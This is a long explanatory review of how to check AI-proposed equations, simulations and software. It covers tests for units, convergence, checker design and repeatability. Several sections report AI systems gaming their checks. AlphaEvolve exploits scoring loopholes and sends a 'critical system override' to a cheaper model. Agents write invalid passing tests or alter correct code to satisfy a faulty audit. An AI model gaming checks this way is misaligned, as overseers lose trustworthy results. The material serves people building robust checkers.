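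Agents understated their uncertainties far more often than they overstated them, which is dangerous because a result with too small an uncertainty can look like a discovery. The same model's results also varied widely between sessions. On the Higgs mass task, Claude Opus 5.5 reached 89% in its best session but averaged 49%. Giving the agents an expert's plan didn't raise the leading models' average score on any task.

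With real data, nobody knows the true value, so a checker can't use the main scoring rule, but it can still use some of the other tests. Many of the low-scoring sessions on the Higgs mass task also failed the goodness-of-fit test, which compares the agent's model with the data and doesn't need the true value. Novák and colleagues note that this test alone would have identified those sessions.

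## Checking proposed equations and simulations

A neuron in a mouse's visual cortex responds most strongly to stripes at a particular angle. A tuning curve is a formula for how its response falls as the stripes turn away from that angle. Neuroscientists usually model it with two Gaussian bumps (bell curves), one for each direction in which the stripes can drift. This model fits single neurons fairly well but doesn't fit the combined activity of many neurons. Researchers can split that activity into patterns and rank them by how much of the variation each accounts for. In recordings, the *n*th pattern's share falls roughly as 1/*n*<sup>4</sup>, so the 20th has about a sixteenth of the 10th's share. Gaussian tuning curves would make the shares fall exponentially. If each pattern had half the share of the one before, for example, the 20th would have about a thousandth of the 10th's share.

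*Characterizing neuronal population geometry with AI equation discovery* reports how a group at University College London used a language model to find a better formula for a neuron's response to stripes at a given angle. Each candidate was a short Python program, and a fixed pipeline scored how well it fitted recordings of single neurons. The model received the code and scores of earlier attempts, along with plots showing where their predictions differed from the data. In *How to collaborate with AI*, published in The Transmitter, the laboratory says the system evaluated a few hundred candidates in 45 minutes and used $8.25 of language-model tokens.

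The winning formula differs from a Gaussian mainly in its exponent. A Gaussian has the form exp(−|θ|²), where θ is the scaled distance from the preferred angle. The new formula replaces the 2 with an adjustable number *p*, which makes it a stretched exponential, a function already common in other sciences. In the mouse data, *p* was usually close to 1, which gives the curve a pointed peak instead of a rounded one.

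The gain in the search's score was modest because the two formulas differ mainly near the peak. The result was convincing because it predicted a property of the population that the search had not tried to fit. Harris (2025), a neuroscientist in the group, explains that for *p* below 2 the patterns' shares fall as a power law with exponent 2(*p* + 1). With *p* = 1 the exponent is 4, which matches the recordings.

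The population consists of the same kind of neurons that the formula was fitted to, so this was not a test on independent data. A perfect description of every neuron would also reproduce the population's behaviour. But the sharpness of the peak strongly affects the population and barely affects the single-neuron score, so the population test could reveal an error that the single-neuron test would mostly miss. The conference poster *AI-Discovered Tuning Equations Explain High-Dimensional Population Codes* reports that the formula also outperformed the classical ones on head-direction cells, which respond when an animal faces a particular way.

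People chose the question, the data and the scoring function, and recognised why the answer mattered. They also proved the link between sharp peaks and the power law. They already knew that smooth peaks couldn't produce the observed population code, but hadn't told the AI system this.

### Why a good fit doesn't establish the law

Nobody knows the true formula for real neurons, so it helps to look at problems with known answers. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) tested several equation-finding systems on twelve such benchmark problems. In the paper's own system, also called AgenticEvolve, language-model agents write and run their own analyses of the data before submitting a candidate formula. In an earlier system, LLM-SR, a language model proposes formulas and an optimiser fits their constants.

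One problem was a driven oscillator, like a weight on a spring that something pushes back and forth. The task was to find a formula for its acceleration from its position *x* and the time *t*. After rounding, the two systems chose:

- AgenticEvolve: 0.800 sin *t* − 3.98*x* − 1.99*x*³ − 0.0495*tx*
- LLM-SR: 0.792 sin *t* − 4.96*x* − 1.85*x*³

AgenticEvolve's formula has the correct form. Its last term makes the spring stiffen with time, so the coefficient of *x* is 3.98 + 0.0495*t*. LLM-SR's formula omits that term and uses a constant 4.96 instead, which is the correct stiffness only at about *t* = 20. By *t* = 100 the correct value is about 8.9, so LLM-SR's formula would be badly wrong.

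On test data from outside the training range, LLM-SR's mean squared error was 2% of the variance of the acceleration, which failed the benchmark's strict tolerance. The typical error was therefore about 14% of the acceleration's standard deviation. The benchmark data contain almost no noise, but with measurement noise of that size, the two formulas would be much harder to tell apart.

In another oscillator problem, a strict tolerance didn't catch a formula with the wrong form. The formula came from a version of AgenticEvolve that Peng and colleagues ran with agents that couldn't run analyses, and its error outside the training range was only about two billionths of the variance. The table compares the forces given by the correct and submitted formulas at different displacements. The forces are calculated from the published formulas without the driving term, which is the same in both.

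| Displacement *x* | Correct formula | Submitted formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.58 | −1.58 |
| 2 | −2.62 | −2.62 |
| 3 | −3.63 | −3.57 |
| 5 | −5.81 | −1.57 |
| 10 | −11.5 | +43.2 |

At a displacement of 10, the correct force pulls the weight back towards the centre, but the submitted formula gives a force that pushes it away. The test data evidently contained no displacements that large.

### Five further checks on an equation

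*Units* are the easiest thing to check. Terms that a formula adds together must have the same units, and the argument of a sine or exponential must have none. A pendulum's period can be proportional to √(*L*/*g*), where *L* is its length and *g* the acceleration due to gravity, because √(*L*/*g*) has units of seconds. √(*Lg*) has units of metres per second, so a checker can reject it without any data. The check rules out little if fitted constants may have any units. Both formulas for the stiffening spring then pass, because a suitable unit for each constant makes every term an acceleration. The specification should therefore list which constants may have units and what those units are.

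*Limiting cases* are extreme or special conditions in which the answer is known. A rule that a spring must pull back at every displacement would have rejected the wrong formula in the table. The checker only has to evaluate the formula at a few large values of *x*, without new measurements. The new tuning curve passes such a test, because setting *p* to 2 gives back the Gaussian.

*Conserved quantities*, such as energy, momentum or mass, should stay constant in a closed system. The checker can run a proposed law forward in time and measure how much these quantities drift. But the specification has to define which systems are closed. An energy test would reject the correct equation for the driven oscillator, because the driving force adds and removes energy. Without the driving term, both formulas in the table would pass, because any force that depends only on position conserves energy.

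*Data outside the fitted range* test whether a formula has captured more than the shape of the curve it was fitted to. These data must be held out from the fitting, and their input variables must vary independently. In three materials problems in the benchmark, strain and temperature rose together along the same straight line in every dataset, including those outside the training range. More data along that line could not separate the effect of strain from that of temperature. To separate them, an experimenter would have to stretch some samples at a fixed temperature.

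*Simplicity* can decide between formulas that fit about equally well. One way to measure it is description length, the amount of information needed to state a formula and then the data given the formula. Virgolin, Desmond and colleagues (2026), in *automodel*, used it to compare formulas for how many galaxies there are of each mass. The score has three parts:

description length = misfit to the data + cost of the constants + cost of the formula's structure

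The misfit is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the data. The structure term is *n* ln *c* plus a penalty for any whole numbers in the formula, where *n* is the number of symbols and *c* is the number of different symbols. For a formula with 20 symbols of 8 kinds, *n* ln *c* is 20 × ln 8, or about 42. Four more symbols of the same kinds would add another 8.3, so they would have to make the data about 4,000 times as probable to be worth including, before counting any new constants.

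Virgolin and colleagues gave a general-purpose coding agent written instructions for this kind of search. Its best formula beat an established one by 36.5 and 15.7 units on two versions of the data, although the two curves look the same on a graph. Even the smaller margin corresponds to odds of several million to one, if the assumed noise is right. Refitting the established formula with the new evaluator improved it by 14 units on one version, so part of that gap came from the fitting procedure. The two versions come from the same survey, with the galaxies' brightness measured in two ways, so they don't provide independent confirmation. A simpler formula from the same search beat the established one on only one version. The instructions still require an external final check, because penalising complexity doesn't correct for picking the best of many candidates.

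Simplicity alone is a poor guide to whether an equation is correct. Peng and colleagues count 18 symbols in both AgenticEvolve's correct formula for the stiffening spring and LLM-SR's wrong one.

### Who should choose, and whether revision helps

Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search*, compared ways of dividing the work between a language model and conventional code. In the version they favour, the language model picks the variables and operations to try, a conventional program builds and fits the formulas, and numerical rules determine which ones to keep. In another version, the language model chooses which formulas to keep. On 74 physics equations, the numerical rules did slightly better and varied less between runs. On one standard oscillator equation, the language model chose poorly, which Xie and colleagues attribute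 to its difficulty in distinguishing similar formulas by small differences in fit.

The favoured version also found a formula for lithium-ion batteries, which predicts a cell's life from *d*, the largest drop in its discharge curve between the 10th and 100th charging cycles. On 40 test cells the typical error was about 20%. The formula is two straight lines that meet at *d* = 0.0411 ampere-hours, and it predicts about 2,470 cycles for a cell with no drop. It is a useful summary of cells like these, but there is no reason to expect the same numbers for a different battery design.

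Most of these systems ask the proposer to revise its best earlier candidates. *Dictionaries, Not Darwin* (Li, 2026) tested whether this revision helps, using 25 equation problems with three runs each. Every method got 100 calls to the same language model per run.

| Method | Median error outside the training range | Runs solved, out of 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh proposals, with no feedback | 0.049 | 16 |
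| Revising the best earlier formulas | 0.045 | 16 |
| Combining several good formulas on instruction | 0.200 | 11 |
| Pooling terms from fresh proposals, with code choosing the best set | 0.000000005 | 50 |

The last method breaks 100 independent proposals into their terms and pools them with some generic terms. Ordinary code then searches for the set of up to six terms that best fits the training data. On a second group of problems, which Li set aside until the method was final, the search solved 24 of 90 runs with the generic terms alone and 23 with the pooled terms, so the language model's suggestions did not increase the number solved in that group.

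Li is a single independent researcher, and the result concerns formulas that are sums of terms. The result doesn't show that all feedback is useless. In Peng and colleagues' experiment, both versions of AgenticEvolve revised their candidates, but the one that could analyse the data recovered the correct form of eleven equations, counting those with negligible extra terms, while the other recovered six. The researchers ran each problem only once. Nobody has reported whether a few hundred fresh proposals would also have produced the new tuning curve. A long history of revision is no evidence that a formula is right. A fair test of the search method would compare it with fresh sampling on the same budget.

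### What a benchmark score supports

Google researchers have used the same kind of search to write whole scientific programs. In their system, a language model rewrites a program and a tree search decides which version to develop next, with the goal of maximising a quality score. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2025) reports 40 new methods for analysing single-cell data that beat the best human-written ones on a public leaderboard, and 14 models that forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions better than the combined forecast of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

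Such a score is stronger evidence for some claims than for others. A hospital forecast is only meant to predict admissions, so a good score on future weeks is direct evidence that it works. A good score on forecasts made after the fact is weaker evidence, because the developers may already know the outcome or the language model's training data may contain it. A leaderboard for single-cell methods shows which method does best on the leaderboard's datasets and measures, but a biologist studying a different tissue still has to find out whether the ranking holds there.

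A high prediction score isn't enough to show that a model has the right mechanism. *Discovering Mechanistic Models of Neural Activity* (2026), also from Google, tested this on a simulated zebrafish whose neural activity had a known mechanism. A score-driven search found models that predicted the activity well, but these models relied on statistical shortcuts. For example, if two neurons respond to the same light, a model can predict one from the other even though they aren't connected. Building known structure into the models was essential for predicting activity under new conditions and recovering the mechanism.

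### Four standards for a simulation

A formula for acceleration doesn't directly give the motion an experimenter observes. Someone has to simulate the motion, and a bug in the simulation could make a checker reject a correct law. Engineers and physicists have four standard ways to look for such bugs.

| Standard | What the checker compares | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solution | the output and a known formula for a special case | bugs in features that the special case doesn't use |
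| Manufactured solution | the output and a function that the tester chose in advance | bugs that the chosen function doesn't trigger |
| Convergence study | runs on finer and finer grids | a wrong equation that the program solves consistently |
| Independent cross-check | the outputs of two programs that use different methods | mistakes that the programs share |

In suitable units, the temperature *u* of a metal rod obeys the heat equation, which sets the rate of change of *u* in time equal to its second derivative along the rod. If the rod has length 1, its ends stay at temperature 0, and its starting temperature profile is sin(π*x*), the exact solution is sin(π*x*) exp(−π²*t*). The middle of the rod should therefore cool from 1 to 0.373 by *t* = 0.1, and a simulation that gives 0.61 has a bug.

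Most equations have no known exact solution for the cases of interest. A tester can manufacture one by choosing a function first and then changing the equation to fit it. Suppose the function is *u* = *t*² sin(π*x*). Its rate of change in time is 2*t* sin(π*x*), and its second derivative along the rod is −π²*t*² sin(π*x*). The two sides of the heat equation differ by (2*t* + π²*t*²) sin(π*x*), so the tester adds that much heating to the equation. The program should then return *t*² sin(π*x*). The function should involve every term of the equation, but it doesn't have to describe a real rod. The same method works if the metal conducts better when hot, which would rule out most exact solutions.

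### Working a convergence test

A simulation divides space into a grid. If the program works correctly, its error shrinks roughly in proportion to *h<sup>q</sup>*, where *h* is the grid spacing and *q* is the order of the method. Halving the spacing should therefore reduce the error by a factor of 2<sup>*q*</sup>.

Suppose the errors on three grids, each with half the spacing of the last, are 0.040, 0.010 and 0.0025. Each error is 4 times the next, and 4 is 2², so the program is second-order and passes if the method is supposed to be second-order. Errors of 0.040, 0.020 and 0.010 would mean the program is first-order, often because it treats the edges of the grid less accurately than the interior. Errors of 0.040, 0.012 and 0.009 would mean that something other than the grid spacing has started to dominate the error.

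```python
from math import inf, log2

def accept(errors, order, target, slack=0.1):
    # errors on successive grids, each with half the spacing
    if len(errors) < 3 or not all(0 < e < inf for e in errors):
        return False
    found = [log2(a / b) for a, b in zip(errors, errors[1:])]
    return (all(abs(q - order) <= slack for q in found)
            and errors[-1] <= target)
```

The last condition is there because a program can converge at the right rate and still be too inaccurate on the finest grid tested.

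The time step usually has to shrink when the grid spacing does. The simplest method for the heat equation is stable only if the time step is at most half the square of the spacing. Halving the spacing from 0.1 to 0.05 lowers that limit from 0.005 to 0.00125, so keeping the old time step may make the computed temperatures grow without bound.

Without an exact solution, the tester can compare the runs with each other. In the second-order example, the results would change by 0.030 between the first two grids and by 0.0075 between the last two, again a ratio of 4. For a second-order method, the error on the finest grid is about a third of the last change, or 0.0025, which matches the true error here. But this comparison can't detect a program that solves the wrong equation. If someone enters half the correct rate of heat flow, the results still converge at second order, but to a mid-rod temperature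 of 0.61 instead of 0.373.

An independent program might catch that mistake, but two programs written by the same language model from the same instructions are a weak cross-check because they can make the same mistake. Nine of the ten particle-physics programs discussed earlier produced the same wrong event count.

### Automatic checks on AI-written simulation code

*A Judge Agent Closes the Reliability Gap in AI-Generated Scientific Simulation* (Yang, 2026) describes a system that automatically applies mathematical checks to simulations. A language model first turns a request into a specification with six parts: the region to simulate, the equations, the boundary conditions, the starting state, the quantities to report and the tolerance. Before the system runs any code, it runs five checks for inconsistent units, missing or conflicting conditions, unstable methods and similar faults. It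 then writes and runs the solver. A final audit tests the output for conservation, symmetry and physically impossible values.

Yang counted silent failures, meaning wrong answers that arrive without any warning, in 134 test cases. There were 56 without the checks, 8 with only the checks before the run, and 2 when the final audit was added. The cases included 12 problems that had guided the design of the checks and 50 inputs written to break the system. The other 72, which 12 outside scientists submitted from their own research, provide the fairest evidence. The system solved 64 of these (89%), compared with 53% without the checks. It rejected five, three of them because the problem had no well-defined answer. Two others ran out of memory, and one gave a wrong answer.

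The two failures that got through all the checks were at bifurcation points. If you press on the two ends of a straight ruler, it stays straight up to a certain force and then bends to one side. Bending to either side is a valid solution, and a tiny disturbance decides between them. Near that point a small numerical error can change the answer completely, so the system's error bound becomes too large to be useful. One failure involved buckling, and the other a fluid flow close to the speed at which its pattern changes. Yang suggests ways to recognise such points, including rerunning the simulation with slightly different inputs, but hasn't tested them.

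Yang's company develops the system, which the paper acknowledges as a significant conflict of interest, although someone outside the company coordinated the 72 tasks. The paper is also inconsistent about how often the checks catch wrong equations in a specification. The language model wrote wrong equations into four of 20 deliberately difficult specifications, and the paper reports in one passage that the checks caught all four and in another that they catch 75% of such errors. The error bounds hold only if the specification is right, so if the 75% figure is correct, some wrong equations would get through, and no later check is designed to catch them.

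### Solving the equations and choosing them

In engineering, verification means testing whether a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means testing whether they are the right equations. All four numerical standards belong to verification. If a real rod also loses heat through its sides, a program based on the simple heat equation can pass all four and still predict the wrong temperature. Detecting that error requires measuring the rod's temperature.

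One of Yang's smaller tests measured both kinds of accuracy in the same simulation of burning methane. The total mass drifted by less than one part in a trillion, but the predicted delay before ignition differed from laboratory measurements by 6.3% on average. An expert's simulation was off by 3.8%, so part of the system's error probably came from how it set up or solved the problem, not from the chemistry.

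Code can detect some mistakes in the choice of equations. When Yang's system ran without its checks on an X-ray scan, it assumed that the scanner had turned through 360° instead of 180°. The program ran normally but produced an image with doubled edges and 5,326 negative values, which are impossible for a quantity that measures how much the body absorbs. A rule against negative values is enough to reject that image, but it wouldn't catch a wrong angle that left every value positive.

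The numerical tests should come before the comparison with measurements, because numerical errors and modeling errors can cancel. If a coarse grid makes a prediction 5% too low and a missing effect makes it 5% too high, the result will match the experiment. A finer grid would make the agreement worse, and a proposer scored on agreement would learn to keep the coarse one.

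## Testing the checker and closing its loopholes

A checker that passes one wrong candidate in 10,000 would be good enough for candidates that people work out by hand, because few groups could produce 10,000 of them. An AI proposer can produce that many in a single run. If all 10,000 are wrong and independent, the chance that the checker accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9999<sup>10,000</sup>, or about 63%. With 1,000 candidates the chance is about 10%, and with 100,000 it is over 99.99%.

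A search usually does worse than this, because it builds new candidates from the ones that scored well, and candidates that come close to exploiting a flaw often score well. Suppose a run has ten rounds of 1,000 candidates, and the false-accept rate starts at 1 in 10,000 and grows by a fifth each round. Over the whole run, the expected number of false accepts is 2.6, compared with 1 if the rate had stayed constant, and the chance of at least one is 93% instead of 63%. One false accept is enough to spoil the result, because researchers usually publish the highest-scoring candidate, and a candidate that exploits a flaw may outscore every valid one.

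### Loopholes that AlphaEvolve found

Georgiev and colleagues call this the "cheating phenomenon". One of their problems, from Paul Erdős, asks whether every convex polygon has a vertex with no four other vertices at the same distance from it. AlphaEvolve had to find a counterexample, a convex polygon in which every vertex has four others at the same distance from it. The first checker treated distances as equal if they agreed to high numerical precision. AlphaEvolve placed many of the vertices in almost the same spot, so the checker counted their different distances as equal.

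The published version of the score closes this loophole. It scales each polygon so that the two vertices farthest apart are at distance 1, measures how much the four most nearly equal distances from each vertex differ, and divides that error by the square of the shortest side. The same error therefore counts 10,000 times as much when the shortest side is 0.001 as when it is 0.1. With this score, AlphaEvolve found polygons in which every vertex is equidistant from three others, which mathematicians already knew to exist, but none in which every vertex is equidistant from four.

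A score can also reward impossible results without any rounding. In another problem, the goal is to find the fewest triangles a large graph can contain, given its share of all possible edges. A graph with half the possible edges can have no triangles, but one with two-thirds of them must contain at least 2/9 of all possible triangles. AlphaEvolve submitted 100 graphs, and the evaluator plotted each graph's share of triangles against its share of edges. The evaluator then joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, which AlphaEvolve had to minimise.

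The area soon came out smaller than the proven minimum. The true curve bulges above the straight line between the two points just described. Halfway between them, the smallest possible share of triangles is about 0.119, but the straight line passes through 0.111. AlphaEvolve had spaced its graphs to cut off as much of such bulges as possible.

The true curve never falls as the share of lines grows, and its slope is never more than 3. The repaired score uses these two facts to turn each submitted graph into an upper limit on the curve everywhere else. With only the two graphs above, the new score puts the halfway value at 0.222. That is too high, but the error now counts against the proposer, which can reduce it only by submitting a better graph. The kissing-number check also makes errors count against the proposer, by tightening its limit to allow for rounding error.

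Georgiev and colleagues noticed the mistake because mathematicians had already proved the optimum. On an open problem, the impossible area might have looked like a discovery. A new evaluator is therefore worth testing first on a solved problem of the same type.

Checkers that test a condition only at sample points are also easy to exploit. Suppose a function must be positive everywhere between 0 and 1, but the checker tests it only at multiples of 0.01. The function 0.001 − sin²(100π*x*) equals 0.001 at every one of those points and falls to −0.999 in between. The same problem arose in the moving-sofa problem, where the goal is to find the largest flat shape that can get round a right-angled corner in a corridor. If the checker tests the shape's position only at certain moments, the shape can pass through a wall between those moments. The researchers scored only the parts of the shape that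 provably stay inside the corridor the whole time, and AlphaEvolve then rediscovered the best sofa known.

Georgiev and colleagues also list unreliable queries to cheap language models among the loopholes. In an experiment with logic puzzles, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that questioned a cheaper model playing a character who didn't always tell the truth. One program sent a "critical system override" telling the model to answer truthfully, and got a perfect score.

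### Testing the checker before the search

The checker's author can look for candidates that exploit loopholes before the proposer finds them. The following acceptance test for the polygon problem takes whole-number coordinates, so every squared distance is a whole number and the code never rounds. The parameter `k` is the number of other vertices that must be at the same distance from each vertex, which is 4 in the open problem.

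```python
from collections import Counter

def side(a, b, c):
    # positive if c lies to the left of the line from a to b
    return (b[0]-a[0])*(c[1]-a[1]) - (b[1]-a[1])*(c[0]-a[0])

def accept(points, k):
    n = len(points)
    if n <= k or any(len(p) != 2 or any(type(x) is not int for x in p)
                     for p in points):
        return False
    for i, a in enumerate(points):
        j = (i + 1) % n
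        b = points[j]
        others = [points[m] for m in range(n) if m not in (i, j)]
        if any(side(a, b, c) <= 0 for c in others):
            return False
        squared = Counter((a[0]-c[0])**2 + (a[1]-c[1])**2
                          for c in others + [b])
        if max(squared.values()) < k:
            return False
    return True
```

For each side of the polygon, the code requires every other point to lie strictly to the left. A simpler convexity test would require only a left turn at each corner, but a proposer could pass it by listing the corners of a unit square twice in order. Every turn would still be a left turn, and each corner would have four listed points at distance 1, because each of its two neighbours appears twice. The simpler test would wrongly accept the square as settling Erdős's question. The stricter test rejects it because the second copy of a corner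 lies on the side instead of to its left.

Before using a checker like this, its author should:

1. run it on known good cases, which it must accept;
2. run it on known bad cases, which it must reject;
3. plant errors, both in valid candidates and in the checker's own code;
4. try cases on the boundary between valid and invalid;
5. use exact or interval arithmetic for the final verdict, even if the search uses something faster;
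6. write a second test and withhold it from the search;
7. have a person examine the winning candidates.

The polygon checker needs at least these cases:

| Test case | `k` | Correct verdict | What it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit square | 2 | accept | a known good case |
| Rectangle, 2 by 1 | 2 | reject | no corner has two others at the same distance |
| Unit square, listed twice | 4 | reject | repeated points |
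| Square of side 2, with an extra point halfway along one side | 2 | reject | three points in a straight line |
| Square of side 1,000,000, with one corner moved outwards along a side by 1 | 2 | reject | distances that differ by one part in a million |

Nobody has found a polygon that works for `k` = 4, so the known good test case comes from an easier version of the problem, run through the same code. The checker also rejects a unit square whose corners are listed clockwise, which is a false rejection unless the specification requires anticlockwise order.

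Planting errors in the checker shows whether the test cases are good enough. Changing `<=` to `<` in the polygon code makes it accept both the square with the extra point and the square listed twice, so the test cases expose the error. Removing the rule that coordinates must be whole numbers changes none of the five verdicts, so the table needs another case, such as a square with a corner at 0.5.

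A checker can reject every bad case in a test set and still have a significant false-accept rate. If it wrongly passes 3% of wrong candidates, it will still reject 100 random ones in a row about one time in 20. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, it would have to reject about 30,000 in a row. Even then, the estimate would hold only for wrong candidates like those tested, and a search tends to find unusual ones. A more useful test is to run a search whose only goal is to get a wrong candidate accepted.

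Because it uses exact arithmetic, the polygon checker can't accept a polygon that needs irrational coordinates, even a valid one. Georgiev and colleagues accepted a similar restriction when they looked for arrangements of points and lines with as many points on lines as possible. Rounded arithmetic can't determine whether a point lies exactly on a line, so they allowed only points with whole-number coordinates and lines with rational slopes and intercepts. Some arrangements can't meet these conditions, so the search couldn't find them.

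The withheld test should use a different method from the main one, because a second copy of the polygon checker with the same tolerance would accept the same crowded points. A person who examines the winners can often spot a problem that neither test covers. For example, anyone who plotted the square listed twice would see only four corners.

### Google's precautions

Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention* lists precautions for AlphaEvolve users against reward hacking, which means raising a score without achieving what the score was supposed to measure. The table lists each precaution, what it catches and what can still get past it.

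| Precaution | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the weight of a sub-score that dominates the total | programs that improve one property and neglect the rest | the same neglect under the new weights |
| Raise the penalty for breaking a rule, and state in the prompt that violations are invalid | violations that gain a little more than they cost | violations that gain more than the new penalty |
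| Fix the random seeds in the evaluator | high scores from a lucky draw | programs that fit that particular draw |
| Test the winners on held-out data | programs that fit the search data too closely | flaws that both tests share |
| Reject code that uses `sys`, `os`, `inspect`, `eval`, `exec`, `getattr` or `setattr` | common ways to reach outside the program | other ways, such as `open`, which can read files; exploits that use only arithmetic |
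| Confirm that code outside the editable block hasn't changed | edits to the surrounding code | code inside the block that replaces a library function while running |
| Run the program twice on the same input | results that change from run to run | programs that set their own lucky seed |
| Be suspicious of runs that finish in microseconds | stored answers | stored answers that the program returns after a delay |
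| Keep the scoring code in a file that the language model can't see | exploits that the model finds by reading the code | exploits that the search finds from the scores |

Penalties and weights only guide the search, so the acceptance test still has to reject any violation. It can also set a minimum for each sub-score, which works better than adjusting the weights.

Fixed seeds make the evaluation repeatable, but if the evaluator always tests the same thousand random points, the search can find a program that does well on those points and badly elsewhere. One solution is to use one fixed seed during the search and another for the final verdict.

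Hiding the scoring code is probably the weakest of the nine. In the triangle problem, Georgiev and colleagues told AlphaEvolve only to produce 100 lists of numbers, without saying what the problem was. It still found a way to get an impossible score.

A cap set of 512 lists is valid whether the program computed it or stored it. A stored answer is a problem, though, when the claim is that the program solves new cases, and running the program on new inputs tests that claim better than timing it does. Google's precautions also don't test whether the scoring code matches the scientific claim. If the checker tested only for left turns, a program could get past them by running for a minute and then returning the square listed twice.

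### When the check is wrong and the code is right

A failed test doesn't always mean the candidate is wrong. *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*, a field report by Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues that OpenAI released in July 2026, provides an example. The report describes eight projects in which AI agents rewrote, maintained or sped up scientific software, mostly for genetics. The people who ran the projects wrote the accounts, and the report's coordinators didn't independently reproduce every result. The projects are also a selected group, so they are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does.

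The program HelixForge plants known mutations in real DNA sequencing data so that developers of mutation-finding software can measure how many of them their programs recover. DNA has two strands, and a planted mutation should normally appear in fragments from both. An early audit of this balance wrongly reported a problem because of how it downsampled the data, i.e. used only some of the fragments. The agents responded by changing the code that inserts the mutations, although the fault was in the audit.

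Small samples can easily cause false alarms like this. If six fragments carry a mutation, they will all come from the same strand about one time in 32 by chance. HelixForge's main benchmark planted 105 mutations per run, so if each appeared in six fragments, about three would look completely one-sided.

Changing correct code to satisfy a faulty test is worse than ignoring the failed test, because it introduces an error that the test doesn't detect. Anyone planning to change the code should first run the test on data for which they already know the right verdict, such as the original sequencing data without any planted mutations. If ordinary genetic variants in those data also fail the balance test after downsampling, the audit is probably at fault.

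HelixForge's early checks also missed errors. Its first versions mishandled overlapping insertions and deletions, producing genomes that looked plausible but were wrong. The developers made the program stop with an error whenever it couldn't make an edit safely.

Agents were no more reliable when they wrote or interpreted the tests themselves. While building svb, a data-compression library, an agent repeatedly simplified the method incorrectly and wrote invalid tests that passed. The developer found these errors only by reading the code at each step. In RustQC, which combines 15 quality-control tools into one, the agent usually detected small differences between its output and that of the original tools but declared them acceptable. The developer therefore used a separate test pipeline to decide whether they were. When agents tried to speed up hifiasm, a genome-assembly program, some early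 proposals skipped rounds of error correction or hard-coded the size of data structures to suit the small development dataset.

### Comparing with an older program

Many of these projects used an existing program as the standard. One project, rustar-aligner, is a rewrite of STAR, a widely used program that finds where in the genome each RNA fragment, or read, came from. STAR has more than 20,000 lines of code and no longer seems to be actively maintained.

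The agents got the new program to agree with STAR on about 90% of the results and then stalled. Several bugs affected the same reads, so fixing one often lowered overall agreement, and the agents then undid the fix. The developers got past this by letting the agents add debugging output to both programs and follow individual reads through them until the results diverged. They also allowed agreement to fall temporarily. One recurring error was using `>=` where STAR uses `>`, which matters only when two values are equal, so it rarely affects the output.

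In a test of 10,000 yeast reads, agreement eventually reached 99.815% for single reads and 99.883% for paired ones. These figures exclude cases where STAR picks at random between equally good positions. The test compared five properties of each result, including the read's position and its confidence score.

Trials in a complete RNA-analysis pipeline revealed further errors. The new program miscounted unmapped reads and left out information about paired reads that a later program needed to estimate gene expression. It also added 33 to every quality score, which doubled the reported average. Quality scores were not among the five properties, so even 100% agreement on those properties would not have revealed this error. A comparison with a reference program should cover every output that later steps use.

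A full dataset can also contain many errors even when agreement on a sample is high. A disagreement rate of 0.185% is about 18 reads in 10,000, but it would be 185,000 reads in a dataset of 100 million. If most of those came from a few genes, the results for those genes could be badly wrong.

Agreement with a reference program shows that the new program reproduces the old one on the inputs and outputs tested, but it doesn't show that either is correct. If STAR aligns a read to the wrong place in the genome, a faithful copy will too. That is acceptable if the goal is a replacement whose results stay comparable with older studies, but showing that the results are correct requires other evidence.

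HelixForge shows why a checker shouldn't always require a new program to agree with an existing one. Its developers compared it with BamSurgeon, the standard program for the same task. BamSurgeon edits the reads and then maps them to the genome again, which leaves a recognisable pattern in almost all edited reads, about 1,971 per run. HelixForge left the pattern in about 0.4 reads per run. A checker that required the same output as BamSurgeon would therefore have rejected HelixForge because its output largely lacked this flaw.

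The developers could judge both programs because they had chosen the mutations and the frequency of each one. HelixForge's average error in frequency was 0.034, compared with 0.076 for BamSurgeon. The test used one person's genome and one region of one chromosome. Outsiders can't inspect HelixForge's source code.

Known answers also exposed errors in a rewrite of bayesm, a Bayesian statistics package that estimates a range of plausible values for each parameter. The basic rewrite matched the original on the averages the developers compared. The agents then added sampling methods that the original didn't have. These methods should take large steps for parameters with a wide range of plausible values and small steps for those with a narrow range, but the agents' code did the opposite. Several tests missed this because the parameters in their models had similar ranges. The error became obvious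 in a model where one parameter's range was about nine times as wide as the others'.

Another extension was a rewrite of an existing add-on to bayesm. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.991 with the original's, but 11 of the 14 average coefficients differed by more than the developers' tolerance, partly because the agents had replaced an adaptive setting with a fixed number.

Li and colleagues also describe an error in the new sampling methods that comparisons of averages missed, because it affected a parameter that measures how quantities vary together. Simulation-based calibration revealed it. The tester draws a true parameter value from the model's starting assumptions, simulates data from it, runs the program on those data, and records where the true value ranks among the program's samples. Over hundreds of repetitions, a correct program should produce every rank about equally often.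 The new method produced ranks at one end too often until the developers fixed the error. This test doesn't need a reference program, because the tester knows the true value in every simulation.

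## Making the analysis repeatable

A checker can confirm a reported number by rerunning the analysis only if the analysis gives the same number every time. The number from an AI-written analysis can change because the model writes different code, because the same code runs on different hardware or with different versions of the language or its libraries, or because the computer does the same arithmetic in a different order.

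### Same code, different numbers

In exact arithmetic, it doesn't matter which two of three numbers you add first. Ordinary floating-point arithmetic rounds after every step, so the order can change the answer. In Python:

```python
>>> (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3
0.6000000000000001
>>> 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)
0.6
```

Computers store numbers in binary, which can't represent 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 exactly. The first calculation rounds 0.1 + 0.2 to 0.30000000000000004 and carries that error forward. The second starts with 0.2 + 0.3, which rounds to exactly 0.5. The difference is harmless in most analyses, but it can change a verdict when a value lies exactly on the limit, as with the touching spheres. The difference can be much larger when big numbers cancel. For example, (10<sup>16</sup> + 1) − 10<sup>16</sup> gives 0, while (10<sup>16</sup> − 10<sup>16</sup>) + 1 gives 1.

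A program that splits a long sum between several processor cores may combine the partial sums in whatever order the cores finish, so rounding can change the total between runs even if nobody edits the code. The programmer can force a fixed order or use a routine such as Python's `math.fsum`, which tracks the rounding errors and returns the same total in any order. Otherwise the checker has to compare results within a tolerance.

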